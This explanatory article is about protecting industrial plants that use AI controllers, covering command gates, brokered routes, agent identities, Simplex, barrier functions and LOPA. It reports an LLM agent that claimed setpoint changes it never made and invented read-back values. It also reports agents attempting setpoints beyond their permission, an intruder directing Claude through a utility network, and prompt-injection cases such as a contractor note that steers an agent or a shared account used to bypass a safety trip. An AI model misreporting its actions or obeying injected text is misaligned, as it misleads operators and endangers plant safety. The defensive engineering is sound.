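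Another recommendation is just-in-time access, which grants a powerful permission only when someone needs it and for a limited period. A vendor's engineer could have access for a two-hour maintenance window. An AI that adjusts a setpoint every hour needs standing permission to do so, but it doesn't need standing permission to install a new version of itself.

Some of the advice assumes a human user. CISA wants multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a device, for privileged remote access and for changes to critical control logic. A program cannot meaningfully supply a second factor if both factors are stored on the same server. The closest equivalent for an AI is a key that cannot be extracted from a hardware module, combined with a person's approval for any change to control logic.

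CISA also insists on emergency access. A failed identity server must not stop an operator from closing the tank's inlet, so plants keep emergency accounts that bypass the usual checks, and audit their use closely. The AI should never hold credentials for these accounts. The agencies say that applying office-style zero trust uniformly across OT is neither reasonable nor feasible.

Plant traffic is regular, which makes forged messages easier to detect. Where secure protocols are not in place, CISA suggests watching for a system that communicates too often, which may reveal a forged sender. For example, if the gate normally writes one setpoint an hour and the DCS receives 20 in a minute under the gate's name, staff can tell that something is wrong without interpreting the values.

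### Data out and commands back

In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners encourage "push-based architectures", in which the plant sends data out for the AI to use and the AI has no persistent access to the OT network. The strictest form uses a data diode, hardware that physically limits data to one direction.

This arrangement suits advisory mode well because the AI's setpoint only has to reach a screen that is separate from the control system. An intruder who takes over the AI can display a bad setpoint but has no network path to the valve.

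A data diode that only lets data out of the plant blocks any command from outside. A firewall that allows only outgoing connections is less strict, because replies can return along a connection that the plant opened. If the plant's software contacts the vendor every minute and applies whatever setpoint comes back, the vendor has remote control of the tank, even though the firewall log shows only outgoing connections. Engineers therefore need to check what the plant does with the replies, as well as which side opens the connection.

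The agencies want new connections to go through the plant's existing DMZ or jump host, a hardened computer that remote users must sign in to before they can reach anything else. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they do not set out a design for a return route. A jump host was designed for people, who may need a whole engineering screen, whereas an AI that sets one level only needs to send one number, and a broker can restrict it to that.

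In a brokered route, the plant pushes its readings to the DMZ, where the AI collects them and leaves a request containing a data point, a value, a reason and an expiry time. The command gate checks for new requests every minute, discards any that have expired and examines the rest. It then sends the outcome back to the DMZ. The broker cannot open a connection into the control zone, and the gate accepts only a number for one of a few listed data points, so files and control logic cannot pass through. If a network fault delays a request from 10:15 until 13:00, the request expires and never takes effect.

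The main alternatives are to run the AI inside the control zone or let a cloud service connect directly to the control system.

| | Inside the control zone | Brokered return route | Direct cloud access |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the outside connection fails | The AI keeps working | Requests stop, and fallback control takes over | Commands stop, possibly partway through a series |
| If an intruder takes over the AI | The intruder is next to the controllers | The intruder can submit requests in a fixed format | The intruder can do whatever the connection allows |
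| Who changes the model | Plant staff install each version | The vendor may, and the gate can check the reported version | The vendor may, possibly without the plant noticing |
| Delay | Short and steady | Seconds to minutes | Variable |
| Best use | AI controllers in closed loop | Slow setpoint changes, especially in approval mode | Reading exported data |

Local hosting fits the zero trust guide's advice to make each zone as self-sufficient as possible. It is practical for a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, whose finished policy needs little computing power, but harder for a large LLM. An intruder who takes over a locally hosted AI is still very close to the PLCs, so the AI should have its own small zone and reach them only through the gate. If staff bring in updates on a USB drive, they should verify the vendor's signature before loading anything.

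Google's cooling system, described earlier, ran in the cloud, but the local control system checked every instruction, so the arrangement was closer to a brokered route than to direct access. With direct access, a thief who steals the vendor's credentials may be able to reach every customer's plant at once. A small utility might accept that risk for a read-only dashboard, but the risk is hard to justify for commands.

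A broker is also an obvious target, since it connects two otherwise separate networks. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who entered a water utility's office network in January 2026 and told Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway and a management platform that linked OT data to the business systems. Pogorelec reports that there was no evidence the intruder reached the control systems.

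In the Booz Allen tests, a model found one gateway with live, authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled that gateway could have sent commands to all 14 and falsified what operators saw. A broker for the tank's AI should therefore hold no controller passwords or open sessions. Only the gate needs write permission, and only for the tank's setpoint.

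### Giving the agent its own identity

The advice on agentic AI that ASD's ACSC published in May 2026 with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries goes further into permissions than either of the OT documents. It sorts the risks into five categories, which apply to a plant as follows:

| Risk category | Example in a plant |
|---|---|
| Privilege | The tank's agent can write to every setpoint on the site |
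| Design and configuration | The broker checks the agent's permissions only when it starts |
| Behaviour | An agent with the goal of reducing alarms raises the alarm thresholds |
| Structural | A forecasting agent invents a demand figure, and the agent that schedules pumps accepts it |
| Accountability | Three agents contribute to a setpoint, and nobody can tell which one made the error |

The guidance is written for critical infrastructure operators among others, but its stated subject is introducing agents into IT environments. For governance in OT, it refers readers to the December 2025 document. Some of the guidance needs adapting for OT. For example, it recommends being able to reverse an agent's actions, which is possible for a database entry but not for water that has overflowed.

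The agencies' advice to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is also harder to apply in a plant, where the risk of a task changes with the state of the process. Raising the tank's setpoint by two points is harmless at 60% but not at 79%, just below the alarm. The agencies want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into higher-risk activities on its own. For the tank, that means withdrawing the agent's write permission whenever the process leaves the conditions specified in the approval.

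ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that each agent have a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys, and that a registry list every approved agent. Systems should refuse any agent or key not on the list. Separate identities matter particularly in control rooms, where operators often share one account. If the agent used that account too, the logs would not show whether a person or the AI had changed a setpoint. Staff also couldn't disable the agent's access without locking out the operators.

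Permissions can become outdated while an agent is working. Suppose the agent signs in at 08:00 with permission to change the setpoint, and an operator moves the agent to advisory mode at 14:00 because a flow meter looks unreliable. If the broker checked the permission only at sign-in, the agent can keep changing the setpoint for the rest of the session. The agencies therefore warn against relying on a decision made at startup and recommend checking each time the agent uses a tool. The extra delay is trivial for hourly setpoints, but a fast AI controller needs the check to run locally so that a slow identity server doesn't delay the control loop.

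The guidance also suggests that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that high-risk actions also require a human decision. Agreement between agents that use the same model is weak evidence, as are an LLM's checks on its own PLC program.

Even an agent with its own identity and narrow permissions can act for the wrong person. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more privileged program to do what they could not do themselves. Suppose a contractor is allowed to file maintenance notes but not to change setpoints. The contractor writes, "Pump test at 15:00, set tank level to 74%." The agent reads the note and requests 74%. The request carries the agent's genuine key, the value is within the approved range, and the log records an authorised change by the agent. But the contractor has changed a setpoint without permission,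 and anyone who stole the contractor's password could do the same.

One remedy is to attach the original requester's identity to each request and allow only what both parties may do:

permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

The contractor does not have permission to change the setpoint, so the broker refuses the request or sends it to an operator. This works when a person asks the agent directly, but it is less reliable when the agent finds the instruction among hundreds of notes, because an LLM cannot dependably report which text led to its decision.

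A plant can avoid relying on such a report by dividing the job between separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, as the agencies suggest. The agent that reads maintenance notes has no write permission and can only send proposals to an operator. A separate AI requests setpoints, using measurements and approved limits but no free text. The contractor's note then reaches the operator as a proposal under the contractor's name. If the operator accepts a setpoint that is wrong for the tank, every identity and permission is still valid, so only a check on the value itself can catch the error.

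## Limits on the commands the AI may send

After the command gate confirms who sent a request, it must check the command against fixed limits. These limits, together with the process conditions in which the AI may act, implement the operating envelope.

### What the gate checks

Suppose the tank's setpoint is 60% and the agent asks for 72%. The gate might apply these rules:

| Check | Rule for the tank | Request to go from 60% to 72% |
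|---|---|---|
| Permitted variable | Level setpoint only | Meets the rule |
| Value range | 50% to 75% | Meets the rule |
| Rate of change | At most 5 points per change and 10 points per hour | Too large a step |
| Preconditions | Good data from all meters, outflow of 1 to 3 m³ an hour, no active alarm, no operator change in the last 30 minutes | Meets the rule |
| Expiry | No more than 5 minutes old | Meets the rule |

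The gate can pass a command unchanged, adjust it to the nearest permitted value, or reject it. Here it could reduce the request to 65%.

Trimming suits a single value that is sensible but exceeds its limit. It is dangerous when the value is nonsense, because it can hide the fault that produced it. If a unit error turns 65% into 650%, a gate that trims everything will send the upper limit, which looks plausible. Trimming is also a poor choice for commands that depend on each other. An AI might ask for 10% more feed to a reactor and 10% more cooling. If the gate passes the feed increase but trims the cooling increase to 5%, the result is a combination that the AI never proposed and nobody tested, so the gate should reject both commands.

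Rejecting a command can be risky because the previous command stays in force. Limiting the size of a change can also be risky. If inflow surges while the tank's setpoint is 74%, the agent may correctly request 60%, but a limit of 5 points per change would only lower the setpoint to 69%. Engineers can allow faster changes in the safer direction if they know which direction that is. In this tank, a high level risks an overflow, but a very low level can damage the pump.

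After writing a value, the gate should read it back from the control system and report the result to the AI. Otherwise the AI may base its next request on a setpoint that never took effect.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) used a gate like this on a real air-drying system, built from commercial machines and a PLC, at a Korean research institute. They asked LLM agents to raise either the temperature of a test chamber or the dew point of the air leaving it. In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint. The gate checked whether the agent had chosen the allowed setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently made a change. It then checked the size of the step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time since the last command.

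The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. The gate refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint the run had no permission to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The refusals should not be read as 25 near-accidents, because Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change, and 11 of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's notes recommend adjusting along with the supply air. The refusals show that an agent will try whatever seems connected to its goal, so a plant cannot rely on the prompt for its limits. Nobody else changed a setpoint during the runs, so the check for recent human changes had nothing to block.

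A gate that checks the AI's commands cannot supply one that the AI fails to send. In one run, the AI sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported making five setpoint changes, and it invented read-back values for four of them. Operators should therefore rely on the gate's log rather than the AI's reports to establish what happened, and the control system should raise an alarm if expected commands stop arriving.

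The gate's code has to run outside the model. *APEXA* (2026) describes an LLM system for experiments at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. The server that commands the motors runs five fixed checks, which cover limit switches, permitted positions, large moves, speed and the duration of manual jogging. The paper reports no failures in 200 tests on a simulated controller, with four different models sending the commands. This is expected, because fixed code compares a number with a limit in the same way whichever model sent it, but choosing the right limits is harder.

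### Acceptable commands in an unsafe sequence

For example, the tank might have a cross-section of 2 m², 0.5 m of room below its interlock, and equal inflow and outflow. One permitted command cuts the outflow by 0.6 m³ an hour, and another raises the flow from an upstream tank by the same amount. Either command alone raises the level by 0.3 m an hour, which leaves 100 minutes before the interlock acts. Together they leave 50 minutes. If the AI reviews the tank once an hour, it can correct either command alone in time, but not both together.

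Repeated commands are also risky when a system responds slowly. In the chamber that Joo and Kim used, temperature responds to the supply-air setpoint with a time constant of about three hours, so only about 5% of the final effect appears in the first ten minutes. An agent that checks every ten minutes might see almost no change and add another degree, then another. Each step would be small, but their effects would eventually add up. A waiting time between commands and a cap on the cumulative change both help prevent this. In these experiments, the cap for the supply-air setpoint was 3°C.

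In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) show how commands within their permitted ranges can still stop a plant. They simulated a reactor and a distillation column with eight ordinary control loops and 11 protective functions, then introduced faults. LLM agents could change setpoints, adjust the feed rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations. In one test, the valve that vented hydrogen from the reactor lost most of its capacity. An agent running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. After about four hours, when the fault had already ended, the plant stopped because a drum connected to the column had run low on liquid.

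In another test, that drum was leaking, and the agent lowered its level setpoint, which made the level controller draw out more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the agent had done nothing. The same change might have been harmless with a sound drum, so besides a range, the gate needed a precondition, such as a ban on lowering the setpoint while the drum is losing liquid for no known reason.

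A plan can also break a rule before it reaches an acceptable final state. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in computer networks, where engineers have long used software to verify changes. It notes that finding a good new configuration is easier than reaching it without breaking a rule on the way. In a plant, the whole plan therefore needs to be checked, including each intermediate state, and checked again before every step in case conditions have changed.

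### The Simplex architecture

Fixed ranges and step limits are easy to test, but they have to be tight enough for the worst conditions. A gate that calculates where the process is heading can allow the AI more freedom when the process is far from unsafe conditions.

Consider a larger tank, with an area of 10 m². Its level is 2.0 m and must stay below 2.5 m. The largest net inflow, meaning inflow minus outflow, is 0.05 m³/s:

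rate of rise = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 m/s  
time to limit = (2.5 − 2.0) / 0.005 = 100 s

The Simplex architecture lets an AI run such a process even if nobody can prove that the AI is safe. It adds a simple controller that engineers have verified and a decision module that switches to that controller when necessary. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a process-control architecture that was then about 20 years old. Engineers have used it in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics, according to *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting such systems from malware.

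The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the process safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states that allow this "recoverable". It describes a common way to set the switching point: subtract a margin from the safety limit, based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks. For the tank, the simple controller closes the inlet. If the valve shuts at once and the module checks every 5 seconds, the level can rise by 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 m between checks. The module must therefore switch once the level passes 2.475 m.

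Control should return to the AI only when the level has fallen clearly below the point where the simple controller took over, perhaps to 2.3 m. Otherwise, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds. Switching can also disturb the process, since a valve that slams shut may cause a pressure surge in the pipe. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' outputs instead of switching abruptly. This is gentler, but part of each command still comes from the unverified controller, so a proof that covers only the simple controller no longer applies.

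The proof does not depend on how the AI works, which is useful for plants. If a vendor replaces the model, engineers still need to test whether the new one does its job well, but the simple controller and the switching rule remain valid for the same tank. The proof does depend on the simple controller and the switching rule running correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A crash of a shared computer could disable everything at once, so there is good reason to put the decision module and the simple controller on separate hardware, as some of the designs in *S3A* do.

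Many plants have a conventional controller that has worked for years but has never been formally verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a controller can serve as a backup, with checks during operation replacing advance verification. The paper proves that the approach is safe and demonstrates it on groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, which did not collide even though the neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The checks need a good enough prediction of what the backup would do next, so engineers must show that the process model is accurate enough, rather than that the old controller is safe.

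### Control barrier functions

Simplex either leaves the AI's command alone or replaces it. A control barrier function gives the gate a rule for trimming it gradually. Let h be the distance to the limit, here 2.5 m minus the level. At every step, the command must satisfy:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is the largest share of the remaining distance that the process may use up in one step. With γ = 0.1, at least 90% of the distance must remain after each step. After n steps, h is at least 0.9ⁿ times its starting value, a lower bound that shrinks but never becomes negative. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the general result that a process that starts within its limits stays within them if every command meets the condition. A smaller γ makes the gate start trimming earlier.

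With 5-second steps, a net inflow Q raises the tank's level by 5Q/10, or Q/2. The condition becomes:

Q/2 ≤ 0.1h, so Q ≤ 0.2h

At 2.0 m, h is 0.5 m and the rule would permit 0.1 m³/s. That is twice the largest possible inflow, so the gate passes a command for full flow. At 2.3 m, h is 0.2 m and the gate must reduce that command to 0.04 m³/s. At 2.25 m the rule permits exactly the full flow of 0.05 m³/s, so the gate starts reducing the command just above that level.

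If the AI keeps requesting full flow, the level reaches 2.25 m after 50 seconds. Without the gate, it would reach the limit 50 seconds after that. The gate slows the rise, so a minute after reaching 2.25 m the level is only at about 2.43 m, and the rise continues to slow.

The gate normally chooses the permitted command closest to the one the AI requested. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is finding a valid h when valves and other equipment have limited power. The distance to the limit works as h for this tank because closing the inlet always stops the rise. That distance can fail as h for a reactor that produces more heat as it gets hotter. At some temperature below the official limit, even full cooling may be too weak to stop the increase, so h has to measure the distance to that temperature instead. Finding that temperature requires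 a good model of the reaction and the cooling system.

The limit also has to hold between control steps. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) handles this by accounting for everything the process could do before the next command. In the tank, the level could rise by 2.5 cm in one step if the outlet pump failed just after a check, so a 2.5 cm margin would keep the level within the limit.

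### When the valve responds late

Now let the valve take 20 seconds to act on a command. For those 20 seconds, water keeps arriving at the old rate. At full flow, this adds:

0.05 × 20 / 10 = 0.1 m

If the level is 2.3 m, the simple rule gives a command of 0.04 m³/s, which would be correct if the valve responded at once. By the time the command takes effect, the level has risen to 2.4 m and h is only 0.1 m. The rule would now allow no more than 0.02 m³/s, but the valve is about to deliver twice that.

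If the level starts at 2.0 m with the valve fully open, the simple rule lets it cross the limit after a little over 130 seconds and settle about 3 mm too high. With γ = 0.2, which is also safe without a delay, the level ends 5 cm too high. So a value of γ that works in a simulator with an ideal valve can cause an overflow in the plant.

The remedy is to apply the rule to the level at the moment the new command will take effect. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) does this by storing recent commands. Here the gate needs the last four, each covering 5 seconds:

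predicted h = h(now) − (Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄) × 5 / 10

It then limits the new inflow to 0.2 times the predicted h. If the valve has been fully open for the past 20 seconds, the permitted flows become:

| Level | Distance to limit | Permitted with no delay | Permitted with a 20-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 m³/s | 0.05 m³/s |
| 2.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.05 m³/s | 0.04 m³/s |
| 2.3 m | 0.2 m | 0.04 m³/s | 0.02 m³/s |
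| 2.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.02 m³/s | 0 |

The gate now begins trimming at 2.15 m instead of 2.25 m. A fixed margin of 0.1 m would also work and be simpler to program, but it would keep the AI 0.1 m below the limit even when hardly any water was on its way. The Simplex switching point must also move, from 2.475 m to 2.375 m.

An error in the assumed delay makes the prediction wrong. The guarantee in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) holds when the predicted state is exact. If the valve begins to stick and takes 40 seconds to respond, full flow adds 0.2 m after each command, twice the calculated amount.

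### Checking an LLM agent's recovery plan

When an LLM agent proposes a series of actions to recover from a fault, the gate has to check their order as well as their numerical values. Engineers can describe the permitted order with a finite-state machine, which lists the operating states and the allowed moves between them. For example, a pump unit might have to go from "failed" to "isolated" before it can go to "standby running".

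*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested whether LLMs could find a valid path from a fault state to normal operation. The tests used 20 randomly generated state machines for each of ten sizes, with 4 to 25 states and up to 300 moves. A validator checked each proposed path one move at a time. If it found a move that the machine did not allow, it returned the path with the error, and the model could revise the path up to five times.

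| Model | Valid first plans, by machine size | Valid after revisions, by machine size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80–100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70–100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25–95% | 30–95% |

Feedback was enough for the two OpenAI models, which are now old. Meta's small Llama model did worst on the largest machines, where only 30% of its final plans were valid. It often proposed a path that the validator had already rejected, even when instructed not to. After five failed revisions, the test program kept the last plan, which is acceptable for scoring a model, but a plant must discard such a plan. The later system by Vyas and colleagues also checks whether the equipment can physically carry out a plan, and it switches to a fail-safe strategy if no plan passes within a set time.

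These machines were abstract graphs with no physics, and a standard search algorithm would have found the shortest path every time. The study is good evidence that a validator can correct an LLM's mistakes, but not that a plant needs an LLM to plan a route through a known set of states.

A second experiment in the study shows why the validator should not rely on an LLM to predict physical behavior. LLMs controlled two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. A decision took 34 seconds on average, while the temperatures kept changing. An LLM's prediction of the temperature 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high, and some of the models' calculations left out heat losses. A validator that accepted such predictions would have trimmed or passed commands based on incorrect physics.

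*OperAItor* moved the tests to a simulated plant with physics, alarms and protective functions. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant if no agent intervened. They compared five arrangements. In the simplest, software checked only that a command had the right format and was within range. In another, a second call to the same LLM reviewed the plan. A third simulated the next 30 minutes on an exact copy of the plant to search for the best available action.

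The other two used fixed rules from Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*. The rules require the agent to cite evidence from the plant's own records, identify the hazard, stay within its authority and follow the operating procedure. Failing any one of them makes the action ineligible, however well it does on the others. One version of the rules also included a 30-minute simulation. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped:

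| Model | Format and range only | LLM review | Simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For three of the models, the choice of check made little difference. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. For Llama, however, the fixed rules reduced stops from 13 to 7. Blocking bad commands was probably not the main reason, because when a single pump failed, the Llama agent did nothing without the rules but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with them. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required form and the rejection messages may have guided the model towards a usable action.

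Checks seemed to matter more when the agent could act more often. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped in nine scenarios with only format and range checks, in 11 with LLM review, and in five with either the fixed rules or the simulation. These runs also used a different method of diagnosis, so the figures are not directly comparable with the table, but they are consistent with repeated commands being dangerous.

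The tests paused the plant while the software decided. For GPT-5 nano in the main comparison, a decision took about 8 seconds with only format and range checks, 28 seconds with the fixed rules and 118 seconds with the simulation. In the tank example, the tank reaches its limit in 100 seconds at full flow, so a decision that takes 118 seconds would come too late. A plant therefore needs limits that can be checked quickly on every command, and can reserve long simulations for slow processes.

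### When the gate's own information is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a gate is only as good as its process model, sensors and list of hazards. The rule for the tank is formally correct, but if the level sensor reads 10 cm low, the gate will let the water settle towards 10 cm above the real limit while its calculation satisfies the barrier condition at every step. Testing the AI more widely would not help, because the fault is in the sensor.

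Model errors are hard to rule out in the published tests. The simulation in *OperAItor* used the same equations and internal state as the plant it was checking, which is impossible with a real plant. Even so, seven stops remained for three of the four models. In four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. In such cases, a gate can reject every bad command without saving production, and the right response may be a controlled shutdown.

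A hazard missing from the gate's rules is worse than an inaccurate number, because the gate does not check for it at all. A gate that limits only the tank's level would allow a series of small setpoint changes that overheated the pump's motor by starting and stopping it 12 times an hour. In a separate test in *OperAItor*, the fixed rules blocked deliberately inadmissible proposals in 12 of 20 cases. Misra and colleagues state that a favourable verdict covers only the evidence, procedures and consequences that engineers have encoded for that plant. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes collecting and organising this knowledge as the largest cost of deployment, and says people still have to review whatever software extracts from safety-critical documents.

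A wrong limit may also cause more problems with an AI than with an operator. If running the tank fuller saves money, an optimising controller may keep the level close to the limit most of the time, where a small error in the limit matters most.

Conservative margins work well for errors whose size engineers can estimate. For the larger tank, they might allow 0.1 m for sensor error, 0.1 m for the valve delay and 0.025 m for the time between checks. The gate would then treat 2.275 m as the limit, which leaves the AI 0.275 m of room instead of 0.5 m. Because the margin takes up nearly half of the usable space, there will be pressure to reduce it once the AI has run for a few months without trouble. Engineers should agree only if they have measured a smaller sensor error or a shorter delay.

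No reasonable margin protects against a valve that sticks fully open or a hazard that nobody listed. Both require a safety instrumented system. For the tank, this could be a separate high-level switch that closes a second inlet valve.

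## Safety functions that do not depend on the AI

The separate switch and second valve protect the tank because they work even if the level sensor, the PLC and the AI are all wrong. Engineers call each barrier of this kind a layer of protection, and they usually put several between a fault and an injury. An AI's mistake is far more dangerous if those layers depend on each other.

### Four layers around one vessel

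*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) works through the example of a vessel that overfills with liquid hydrocarbon. Once the vessel is full, the pressure rises to 1.6 times the design pressure. The vessel ruptures, the escaping liquid catches fire, and someone nearby dies. The company's target is for this to happen no more than once in a million years.

| Layer | What it does | Failure figure |
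|---|---|---|
| Normal control | One loop holds the level and another vents excess pressure | The level loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year; the pressure loop fails to act 1 time in 10 |
| Alarm and operator | A high-level alarm sounds and an operator responds | 1 time in 10 |
| SIS | A high-pressure trip opens a vent to the flare | To be calculated |
| Relief valve | Opens mechanically under pressure | 1 time in 100 |

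Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the chance that each layer fails. Beedle also allows for a 1 in 10 chance that someone is nearby. If the level loop fails and every other layer except the SIS counts, the result is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 deaths a year

That would meet the target without any SIS. But the alarm takes its reading from the level loop that has just failed, so it may never sound. The pressure loop runs in the same control system, so under strict LOPA rules it doesn't count either:

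0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 deaths a year

The risk is 100 times higher than it first appeared. Operator errors during start-up add 0.00002, bringing the total to 0.00012. To reduce this to the target, the trip may fail no more than once in every 120 times it has to act. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) cautions that even a correct calculation gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

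Now suppose that an AI chooses the level setpoint and sends a dangerous one every two years on average. If it can also change the alarm threshold and the pressure loop's setpoint, neither of those layers counts against its mistakes:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 deaths a year

The total rises to 0.00062, and the trip may now fail at most once in 620 demands. If the AI can write to the level setpoint and nothing else, both layers count and its mistakes add only 0.000005. The trip then needs to be only slightly more reliable than before, failing at most once in 125 demands. Restricting the AI to one data point therefore means the company does not have to make the trip five times as reliable.

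### What the layers share

Beedle considers the strict independence rule too cautious in some cases. If the whole control system failed, the plant would probably shut down and the vessel would lose its feed. A fault that disables only the level and pressure loops is very unlikely if they use separate input and output cards. Counting the pressure loop would reduce the required SIL of the trip from 2 to 1, which could save a lot of money.

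The argument is reasonable for hardware faults, but it fails if an AI can write to both loops. The AI could send both loops a bad setpoint while every card works correctly. The command gate described earlier may stop some of those commands, but it does not protect against a faulty level sensor if it reads that same sensor.

A shared engineering account is worse. If an engineer uses one login to program both the DCS and the SIS, and an LLM agent works under that login, a single prompt injection could lead the agent to raise the level setpoint, move the alarm threshold and bypass the trip. Only the relief valve would remain, because it has no software. Multiplying failure probabilities, as LOPA does, is not valid here because it assumes that layers fail by chance, whereas an attacker would disable them together. A shared network creates the same danger if an attacker can reach both systems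 through it.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that remote diagnostic systems could affect safety functions by changing their software or settings. It also says engineers have to examine what the control and safety systems share, including power, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff. For instance, if a technician calibrates the control sensor and the trip sensor against the same faulty gauge, both will be wrong.

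Duplicate equipment has this weakness too. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) includes a trip with two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. On its data, one valve tested once a year would fail about once in 105 demands. Two valves that failed independently would both fail about once in 8,000. But if 10% of dangerous failures affected both valves at once, the pair would fail about once in 950.

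The vessel's trip therefore needs its own pressure sensor, logic, vent valve and engineering account. The AI may read the trip's status over a one-way connection but should not be able to change, bypass or reset it. HSE advises that trips should not normally reset themselves, and an AI that could reset one would defeat the purpose of that advice. HSE also recommends fail-safe designs, such as a valve with a spring that moves it to its safe position when power or signal is lost.

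### Safety integrity levels

Two standards cover the design of such a trip. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industry. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) explains that under IEC 61508, engineers specify both the action a safety function must take, such as opening the vent above a certain pressure, and how likely that action must be to succeed. The SIL grades this required likelihood.

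For a function that has to act less than once a year, engineers measure the chance of failure per demand. For one that acts more often or continuously, they measure dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the bands:

| SIL | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
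| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel's trip needs SIL 2 whether it is allowed to fail once in 120 demands or once in 620, so designers need the exact failure limit as well as the SIL. If the AI caused more than one demand a year, the per-hour column would apply instead.

A company also may not claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, unless it builds the system to IEC 61508. Brown explains that this stops companies from making unrealistic claims for their controls to justify a weaker safety system. The same limit should apply to an AI controller in the normal control layer. When the control system counts as a layer of protection, a company may claim only that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10, according to HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory.

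A trip's calculated reliability also depends on how realistically engineers account for its weaknesses. The 61508 Association's example has three pressure sensors, two of which must agree, and the two valves. The first calculation gives a risk reduction of 777, meaning one failure in 777 demands. A more realistic allowance for shared failures among the sensors lowers this to 717. Allowing for tests that miss some faults, such as a valve test that doesn't check for internal leaks, lowers it to 295. If a plant needed a risk reduction of 620 because of its AI, this trip would meet the requirement on the first calculation but not on the last.

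In that final figure, the valves account for about 80% of the failure probability and the logic for less than 0.1%. Replacing the logic with an AI would therefore barely improve the reliability of a simple pressure trip, and it could introduce mistakes that these calculations do not include.

### Why learned models fit the standards poorly

The calculations cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that seizes. A design mistake causes systematic failures, because it is present from the start and has the same effect whenever the same conditions arise. The standards control such mistakes mainly by requiring engineers to write down what the software must do, trace each requirement into the program and test the program.

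In TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC examined how far this works for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

With a trained model, the training data largely replace the written specification, so engineers have no individual requirements to trace. They also can't verify each protection separately, because adding examples of a blocked vent to the training data may improve how the model handles blocked vents but change how it responds to a failed pump. Testing is also harder because most learned models aren't structured like the problem they solve. An ordinary program roughly is, which helps testers choose cases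 that exercise each part.

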